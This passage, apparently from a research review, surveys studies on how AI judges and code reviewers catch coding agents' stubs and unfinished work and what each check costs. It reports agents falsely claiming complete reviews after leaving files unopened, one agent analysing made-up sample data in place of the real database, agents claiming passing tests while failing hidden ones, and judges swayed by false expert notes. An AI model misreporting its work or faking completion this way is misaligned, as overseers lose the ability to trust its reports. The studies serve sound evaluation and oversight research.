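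| Tool-using judge, no trajectory | 8% | 11% |
| Ordinary judge with trajectory | 26% | 34% |
| Tool-using judge with trajectory | 9% | 11% |

Without the trajectory, the tools helped the judge recognise finished work but didn't make it better at catching unfinished work. The judge without tools rejected almost everything, so it rarely accepted an unmet requirement. With the trajectory, the judge without tools became much more lenient towards unfinished work, while the tool-using judge hardly changed. This is some evidence that looking at the files makes a judge less likely to be misled by an agent's account of its own work.

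Access to tools didn't reliably prevent the judge from giving too much credit. Without the trajectory, the tool-using judge credited another agent, GPT-Pilot, with meeting 53.0% of its requirements, but the experts found that it had met only 44.8%.

Letting the judge locate relevant files raised its agreement with the experts about as much as letting it read files. On OpenHands' work, agreement was 65% when the judge could only answer the question, 76% when it also had the project map, 82% when it could also read files, and 90% when it could also locate the relevant ones.

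*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 516 attempts at 155 tasks. The tasks involved web research, files and databases, and office software, but no programming. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could inspect the state the agent had left. Access to tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score from 59.0% to 72.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%. GPT-5 mini's gain ranged from less than two points on database tasks to 31 on presentations.

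If half the attempts are successful, a judge that accepts every attempt has an F1 score of 67%, so GPT-5 mini with tools was only moderately better than that. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% without tools, which is higher than GPT-5 mini with them, although Shi and colleagues write that their tool-using judges consistently beat the best judges without tools.

Judges did better when they were allowed more interaction with the environment, especially if their original limit was very low. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini improved when its reasoning effort went from low to medium but got worse at high, while DeepSeek scored about the same with its reasoning mode on or off.

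### Files the reviewer never opens

A reviewer that can open any file won't necessarily open all the files it should. Smyth and colleagues measured this with OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks. The agents wrote one-page reviews instead of pass or fail verdicts, so the results are about how thoroughly agents review and how honestly they describe it. The researchers had planted defects in the material:

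| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4, including full card numbers that the service stores and returns |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4, including a batch request that checks permission for the first account only |
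| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 incorrect steps |
| Planning a software team's next sprint | 519 | 3, including a backup job that reports success while failing |

None of these is exactly a stub, but some are close. The fraud alarm exists but does nothing, the permission check covers only one of many cases, and the backup job hides its failure much like a silent fallback.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked in their developers' own coding tools. The four open models worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each task's material fit in every proprietary model's context window, so these models could have read all of it.

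Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file appeared in the output of any of the agent's tools. Even by this generous definition, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the reader, either by claiming the review was complete (52.8%) or by not mentioning the gap (27.5%). The share of incomplete runs with misleading reviews ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three GPT models.

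| Type of run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and didn't say so | 213 | 42.0% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, but the figures combine five tasks of very different difficulty, and many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. Readers could also tell from the admissions that somebody still needed to check the rest.

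Whether the agent reported a defect depended far more on what it had read than on the wording of the review. It reported the defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in the agent's tool results, and 1.8% of the time when any of those lines were missing.

Splitting the work among helper agents improved coverage. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited this delegation. Requiring it raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%, but far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reviews fell from about 46% of all runs to about 31%.

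The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because agents handled simpler collections too well for the problem to appear. The rates are probably higher than for a typical pull request. A reviewer of the invoice feature has only a few changed functions to read and might well read them all. The file they don't open is likely to be the one containing the export job.

### When the judge overrules its own evidence

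A judge can also collect the right evidence and give the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa et al., 2026) studied how tool-using judges respond when someone has told them the answer in advance. The judges decided whether an agent had completed its task, with access to the agent's full trajectory and tools for investigating the result. The tasks came from AJ-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks.

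Each judge assessed an attempt three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a note in the judge's instructions that contradicted the first verdict. If the judge had passed the work, the note said that a domain expert had reviewed it and determined "with confidence" that some requirements were unmet. If the judge had failed the work, the note said the expert was confident that the agent had met them all. The note gave no reasons or evidence.

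Brown and colleagues put the effect at up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Results for individual judges on individual sets of tasks varied much more, from 3% to 77%, although the highest figure comes from just 47 verdicts. The table combines all the tasks:

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% |
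| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes but the least accurate with false notes, so a team that chose its judge by accuracy without notes would have picked the one most easily swayed. Sonnet 4.6 looks much steadier, but over half of its verdicts were on SWE-bench tasks, where another copy of Sonnet 4.6 had done the work. It changed only 10 of 393 correct verdicts there, perhaps because it favoured work like its own.

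Even without a misleading note (first column), these judges were wrong about a quarter of the time or more, despite having the trajectory and the tools.

In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the records, spot-checked several and found everything correct. It then failed the agent because of the note, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Brown and colleagues call this over-trust, and it accounted for 67% of harmful reversals by one Claude judge and 75% by the other. Other reversals happened because the judge invented a reason or stopped investigating too early, and these were more common with the two open models.

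A panel of three language models sorted the reversals into these types. It agreed with human annotators on only 74% of the cases that both labelled, and it classified too many reversals as invented reasons. But the annotators also found over-trust to be by far the most common type.

In one example of stopping too early, the agent's work was close to a stub. The task was to analyse a company database of about 300,000 employees, but the agent created its own tables of 12 made-up employees and analysed those. Without a note saying the work was finished, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. With the note, it made 11 tool calls instead of 30 and never queried the real tables. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created sample data, but called this a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete.

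That example is unusual, because false notes more often made judges too harsh than too lenient. SWE-bench Verified was the exception:

| Tasks | Successful work rejected after a false "incomplete" note | Failed work accepted after a false "complete" note |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

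Each percentage covers only work that the judge had assessed correctly without a note. Most of these errors would lead a team to throw away good work rather than accept stubs. But false reassurance had the larger effect on SWE-bench Verified, the set most like ordinary code review. Brown and colleagues suggest that the agents' own passing tests may have made judges reluctant to fail the work. They also suspect that some judges had seen these widely used tasks in training. Terminal-Bench, which also involves technical work on a computer, had the lowest rate of false reassurance, so it's unclear which result would hold for pull requests.

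The notes in these experiments were unusually forceful. A weaker note, whose writer said they had "only skimmed this quickly" but thought the agent might not have finished, still overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's note. In a related test, Sonnet 4.6 had to identify the types of error in a failed attempt. A claim from a domain expert affected its answers about twice as much as the same claim from an earlier language-model judge. Asking it to check for certain errors had much less effect than telling it the errors were there. Teams could reduce the problem by passing one reviewer's conclusions to the next as questions.

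It isn't clear that telling the judge to work harder would help. In runs where they investigated for longer, the two Claude judges reversed correct verdicts somewhat more often, and the open models did so less often. Brown and colleagues argue that investigation alone can't fix the problem in the Claude judges. But they didn't control how long a judge worked, and judges may spend longer on ambiguous cases, where a note has more influence.

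A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable removed roughly 70% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals, and also 60% of the cases where a note had corrected a wrong verdict. Some of those corrections were lucky, but in about a third of the corrections across all four judges, the note had prompted a useful check that the judge had skipped. A judge that ignores every earlier review would lose these useful corrections too.

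### Bugs in files the reviewer has read

Reviewers also miss visible faults when no expert's note has misled them. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether companies could let AI both write and review code with little or no human supervision. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing an ordinary bug, rather than a stub, that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and developers found the other half afterwards.

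The reviewing agents got the project, the change and its description, and weren't told there was a bug. They could run code and ranked their comments by severity. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Its rate was 79.6% for bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% for those they had missed.

| Reviewer | Comments per review | Known bug in first comment | Known bug in first five comments |
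|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 72% |

Yang and colleagues describe the rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, over about five months, as a steady improvement in reviewing. The improvement is much smaller when only the first comment is counted. Opus 5 found more bugs partly because it made more comments, and making more comments is useful only if people read them all and most are right.

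The study has no false-alarm rate. Every pull request contained a known bug, so there were no clean ones on which to count false alarms, and the researchers didn't check whether comments about anything besides the known bug were correct. If one of Opus 5's comments matched the known bug, about five others in a typical review concerned something else. Some of those may have described real problems that nobody had recorded, and others may have been wrong.

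The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further pull requests from two very large private codebases at one company. One reason is that only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The private code also can't have been in the models' training data, while the public projects and their bug fixes could have been. Most companies' code is private too, so the lower results may be a better guide to what those companies should expect.

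Across six leading models, the agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Opus 5 commented on the right file in 91.9% of reviews and identified the bug in 75%. Most of the failures therefore came from misunderstanding code that the agent had opened. In OverclaimBench, by contrast, agents often didn't open the relevant files. The difference makes sense because a pull request shows a reviewer where to start, unlike a folder of 500 documents.

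Some of the missed bugs had reassuring text beside them. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request description both stated what a condition was meant to do. The condition didn't do that, but every model approved it. In another case, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as the correct example and checked the rest of the file against it.

Smyth and colleagues noticed something similar when they gave a model a single faulty proof to review. In the reviews that approved the proof, the model described the faulty step in its correct textbook form and didn't mention the change. It also claimed that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. They suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar argument and didn't check the one on the page. A reviewer could make the same mistake with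 `get_rate` by writing that it "looks up the daily rate", because functions with this name normally do.

Running the function would immediately show that description to be false, but the reviewers in Yang and colleagues' study ran code in only about 8% of their turns and spent 75% reading and searching. Opus 5 ran code slightly more often than average, which helped it find a few bugs that other models missed. For example, when it reviewed a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, it collected about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code, and reported that livestream pages gave a usable video ID in only two of nine cases.

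## Which checks catch stubs, and what do they cost?

The table shows how five checks perform on the four faults in the invoice feature. It assumes that whoever runs each check knows the request but has no hint of what is wrong.

| Check | Constant exchange rate | Unfinished euro refund | Silent fallback | Forgotten export job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax-tree search for stub patterns | Found | Found | Found, if the search covers empty error handlers | Missed |
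| Search for new code that nothing calls | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| List tracing each requirement to code and to a test | Found, if the list asks for a test in a second currency | Found, if refunds are on the list | Missed | Missed |
| Tests by someone who hasn't seen the code | Found, if they try a second currency | Found, if they test refunds | Missed | Missed |
| Running the feature end to end | Found, if the run uses a second currency | Found, if the run includes a refund | Missed | Found, if the run continues into the accounts |

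No single check finds all four, but the syntax-tree search and the end-to-end run can together. The search examines error-handling code that ordinary use never triggers, and the run can reach code that the agent never touched.

### Searching the code

A parser turns a program's text into a syntax tree, which records where each function, condition and error handler begins and ends. The search goes through this tree and reports every function that, apart from its docstring, is empty or only returns a fixed value. It also reports each `raise NotImplementedError` and each error handler that does nothing. The export job has none of these patterns, so the search does not report it.

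*AI-SLOP Detector*, a published tool for Python, looks for all of these patterns and about 20 others. The project's description gives no accuracy figures. In "hard" mode, the tool fails a build when the score reaches 70 out of 100 or it finds three critical patterns, so a pull request with one or two stubs could still pass.

Abstract methods cause false alarms in a search for stubs, though the search can skip functions the programmer has marked as abstract. The system in *AECP* (2026) avoids the problem by generating the stubs itself before agents fill them in, so its checker can treat any `NotImplementedError` left in those functions as unfinished work.

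Real constants are harder to exclude. A function that returns the month in which the tax year starts is correct, but its code looks just like a hardcoded return. A check can allow for this by reporting constant returns only from functions that take arguments and ignore them, as `get_rate` does. But an agent can defeat this rule with a line such as `return 1.08 if currency == "EUR" else 1.0`. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, therefore recommends slightly changing any input that the code treats as a special case, and comparing fixed values in the code with the answers the tests expect. An exact comparison would miss this stub, because the code contains 1.08 and the test expects 108.

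These searches take very little time. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes a checker that looks for contradictions within a project, such as code that reads a setting nobody has defined, and takes a median of 47 milliseconds per file. In 336 pieces of code by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found 67 faults, 65 of which had passed type checks, tests and security scanners. The categories in which Mothukuri and Parizi manually confirmed every finding account for only 20 of the 67 faults.

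However, that checker would probably pass the whole invoice feature. It accepts a branch that ends in an exception, as the refund branch does, and `get_rate` returns a number as it should.

A search for unused code starts from the places where a program can begin, such as web pages and scheduled jobs, and follows every function call. It then lists the new functions it never reached. It can wrongly list functions that a framework or an outside program calls. The search finds nothing in the invoice feature, because the program uses all the new functions, but it would have found the asynchronous functions that Greenblatt's agent wrote and never connected.

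Some code runs without having any effect. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited an open-source agent system whose documentation lists 25 modules with names such as "causal reasoning". Language-model agents traced what each module computed and found that in 18 of the 25, the result never reached any output. The program called one method whose body was empty, which a search for uncalled functions would miss. The audit covers only one system, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure how consistently the agents reached their verdicts.

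Tracing outputs wouldn't expose `get_rate` either, because its 1.08 does reach the invoice. The function fits better in Chen and colleagues' "called-but-content-blind" category, which covers code that runs but ignores the content it should depend on.

### Tracing requirements to code and tests

A requirement list has one row for each thing the user asked for, with the code that does it and a test that would fail without that code. An empty cell means something may be missing. In an example from *TraceDev* (2026), a specification requires a travel agency to have logged in, but the generated code never checks this. The main steps all work, so the gap is easy to miss without a row for that condition.

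Finding the right code is the expensive part. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, tested several methods on three projects with known links between requirements and files:

| Method | Real links found | Proposed links that were right | Proposals to check per real link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for similar text, then ask a model about each file | 42.3% | 43.6% | About 2 |
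| Give one model the whole codebase | 80.9% | 17.8% | 5 to 6 |
| Have two models argue and a third decide | 71.0% | 24.5% | About 4 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the one before it. The text search did badly when the code and the requirement used different words. It found only two of six relevant files for a requirement about tourists' feedback, and it would probably miss the export job for the same reason. A model given the whole codebase might list the export job, along with several irrelevant files.

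A link also doesn't prove that the code works. *ReqToCode* (2026) turns each requirement into an element of the program so that a compiler can detect broken links, but a stub can refer to a requirement just as finished code can. The test column matters more for `get_rate`, and it needs tests in more than one currency.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments*, Altunhan, Kamalı and Tüzün (2026) trained models to judge completeness directly. The models sorted pull requests by whether they left out part of the issue, added unrelated changes, did both or did neither. The best model was right 66% of the time. In an earlier sample that the paper cites, 68% of pull requests did neither and 16.5% left something out. Always answering "neither" would therefore have scored about as well on that sample.

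Wang and Xu (2026) report in *PAIChecker* that their system detects mismatches between issues and pull requests with up to 92% accuracy. The system checks the material used to build coding benchmarks, so that figure may not hold for agents' unfinished work.

### Independent tests and end-to-end runs

The invoice test is weak because the same agent wrote the test and the stub. In an experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI worked through 36 steps under a file of project rules. At every step, its own tests passed and its final message said so. In 11 of them, its code failed most of the hidden tests, which checked what the task had specified. All the exaggerated claims in the main experiment came from this agent under one set of instructions, so the rate doesn't describe agents in general.

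*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature over several stages, also found that an agent passing its own tests is weak evidence that it will pass the hidden ones. Sometimes a test covered the right behaviour but had the wrong expected answer, as the invoice test does. In 94.9% of cases after a failed stage, agents did not notice the earlier error at any point.

An independent tester, who can be a person or a model, works from the request without seeing the implementation and gets the correct answers from somewhere other than the code. For `get_rate`, that means looking up official rates for several currencies and dates. The main drawback is the time it takes to work out what to test. Hidden tests can still miss shortcuts, and *EvilGenie* (2025) reports several that passed. It suggests using such tests as an inexpensive first filter to reduce calls to a language-model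 judge.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* recommends requiring a test that fails on the old code. FrontierCode also uses this check, and the invoice test would pass it. The guide's other main suggestion, following the most important path from input to output, would work better because anyone who traces an invoice total back to its exchange rate will find `return 1.08`. The guide allows about three minutes for this in a ten-minute review.

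In an end-to-end run, a tester uses the whole program as a customer would. For the invoice feature, the tester would bill a customer in yen, compare the total with a published rate, refund the invoice, run the nightly export and look at the accounts. This requires a working copy of the accounting system, which can take more work to set up than all the other checks. The database works during a normal run, so the tester would still miss the silent fallback unless they made the database fail on purpose.

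### Measuring a team's own reviewers

A team can find out how many stubs its reviewers miss by planting some, which is much faster than waiting for real ones. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of a sample of 100 items with two defects, where one miss changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points.

The planted stubs should be in otherwise sound pull requests. Xu and colleagues created two useful patterns for their deception benchmark. In one, a function only raises `NotImplementedError`. In the other, the same function sits beside a working version that nothing calls. A team can imitate the forgotten export job by removing the changes to one file from a complete pull request.

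The team also needs pull requests without stubs, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted stub. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) used 30 pull requests, 25 with planted defects and 5 without. Each defect had a detection rule, which was written before the pull request was opened and checked to match the new code but not the old. Reviewers should know that the team runs such tests, but not which pull requests are involved. Somebody must remove the planted stubs before release.

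Suppose a company plants 40 stubs over three months and its reviewers catch 26, or 65%. They also catch 39 real stubs in that time. If real stubs are as hard to spot as planted ones, those 39 are about 65% of the real total. The total is then about 60, and about 21 got through. In general, if c is the share of planted stubs that reviewers catch,

real stubs missed = real stubs caught × (1 − c) / c

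A combined rate can be misleading when some stubs are much easier to spot than others. The same results might break down like this:

| Kind of stub | Planted | Planted stubs caught | Real stubs caught | Estimated real stubs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises `NotImplementedError` | 20 | 19 (95%) | 25 | 1 |
| Hardcoded return | 20 | 7 (35%) | 14 | 26 |

The estimate of missed stubs rises from 21 to 27, nearly all of them hardcoded returns, but it is still very uncertain. With only 20 hardcoded returns planted, their true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 18% to 57%, which would mean between 11 and 63 were missed. The calculation also fails if the planted stubs are more obvious than real ones, or if reviewers read more carefully because they expect a test.

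If a language model decides whether a reviewer's comment describes the planted stub, its mistakes affect the result too. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, corrects for this with a formula:

corrected catch rate = (p − f) / (s − f)

Here p is the catch rate measured by the model, s is the share of genuine catches it counts correctly, and f is the share of invented defects it wrongly counts as caught. If p is 40%, s is 95% and f is 10%, the corrected rate is about 35%.

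Past reviews can give a rougher estimate without planting. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) had Claude turn one team's old review comments into 57 checks, then apply them to about 500 merged pull requests. Claude found about 700 problems, and neither people nor bots had raised 71% of them. Individual reviewers had raised between 0% and 38% of the problems in the pull requests they reviewed, with a median of around 20%. But this method finds only the kinds of problem that someone on the team had already commented on.

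### Changing the review itself

The most common suggestion is to make pull requests smaller. In a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 55% found large or multi-file changes by agents difficult to review. GitHub's guide advises asking for a smaller pull request when a change touches more than five unrelated files or a reviewer can't state its purpose in one sentence. But di Biase and colleagues found that splitting changes reduced false alarms without helping reviewers find more defects. Splitting can also hide missing work. If the agent delivered conversion and refunds separately, each pull request could look complete even though neither included the export job.

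Another idea is to hide the agent's description until the reviewer has read the code. No published experiment seems to have tested this with people, but Advani's best judge improved only slightly when it didn't see the agent's closing message.

Farrag's experiment suggests that hiding too much from the reviewer would be harmful. Farrag planted defects in 47 software design documents and had a model review them, with or without a scripted conversation in which the developer and an agent had agreed on the design. With the conversation, the model found 94.8% of the decisions missing from the document, compared with 62.4% without it. The conversation made almost no difference to how well the model found defects visible in the document itself. The experiment used designs rather than code, but it would be sensible for code reviewers to read the request first, then the code, then the agent's account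 of it.

A review page could also list each of the agent's claims next to the evidence for it. For example, "all tests pass" would have a test log beside it, while "full multi-currency support" would have only a euro test. This layout is also untested, although Luo and colleagues' reviewers did better when they had specific questions to check.

*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed proposal, a three-level workflow. Seventeen practitioners described their problems with reviewing agents' code, and seven of them returned to sketch solutions. In this workflow, the reviewer starts with an overview of the change, such as a diagram or a guided explanation. The reviewer then goes through one file at a time, with risk ratings and a language-model judge's verdict. At the last level, the reviewer sees the change broken into its smallest independent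 pieces, each linked to the part of the prompt it addresses.

Those links could help with stubs, since a request with no corresponding code would stand out. The risk ratings might not help, because in the practitioners' sketches they depend on how often people have changed a file or line before, and a new function like `get_rate` has no history.

Heander and colleagues then showed an animated demonstration to developers. They received 97 survey responses but discarded 54 as probably written by language models. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 63% expected the tool to reduce their review effort. Average ratings were 3.50 out of 5 for the overview, 3.69 for the file level and 3.91 for the smallest pieces. Nobody reviewed real code with the tool, so the study can't show whether it helps people catch more faults.

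### Should people still read the code?

In the survey of 203 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents. Some developers have stopped reviewing code this way. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, describes a rule of never reading the code. Martin writes the requirements and never leaves them to the agents. Agents write tests for the requirements, several different models act as reviewers, and Martin then tries the finished program as a user would. Martin argues that human review was mostly about style and egos, and that repeated reviews by models are now cheap.

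Cate's data give this view some support. Of 345 problems that reviewers missed and Claude could trace, 20 were followed by a fix to the same lines, compared with about 17 expected by chance. But the follow-up lasted six weeks at most, so people had little time to notice a stub.

The opposing view is that somebody has to understand a change and answer for it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 59.5% of respondents described conditions for reviewing AI-written code, such as a human explanation or a clear owner. One respondent doesn't consider a mostly AI-generated pull request ready for review if no person can explain or maintain it. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, want people to keep control of the main decisions, partly so that teams continue to understand their own software. Martin concedes that giving up review weakens this understanding,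 because reviewing was how people learned the codebase.

Some proposals fall in between. In *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, Bakker (2026) puts the responsibility on the developer who submits the change, who needn't know every line but must know how the program's behaviour has changed and where the gaps are. Many pull requests can then merge without a second reader. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) would base the amount of review on how much damage a failure could do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. By that standard, an invoicing system needs far more review than a weekend project.

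None of these writers offers a controlled comparison, but the case for running the code to catch stubs is strong. Running the function on one yen invoice exposes a constant exchange rate, however tidy the code looks. Reading is still useful for code that ordinary runs don't reach, such as the save handler.

The fault in the export job is the hardest for either method to catch. A person reading the diff doesn't see it, and Martin's method finds it only if the requirements mention the accounts. Martin admits to not having fully solved how to keep requirements accurate at this speed. Either method needs somebody who knows that the accounting system reads every invoice, and people have often learned such things by reading code.
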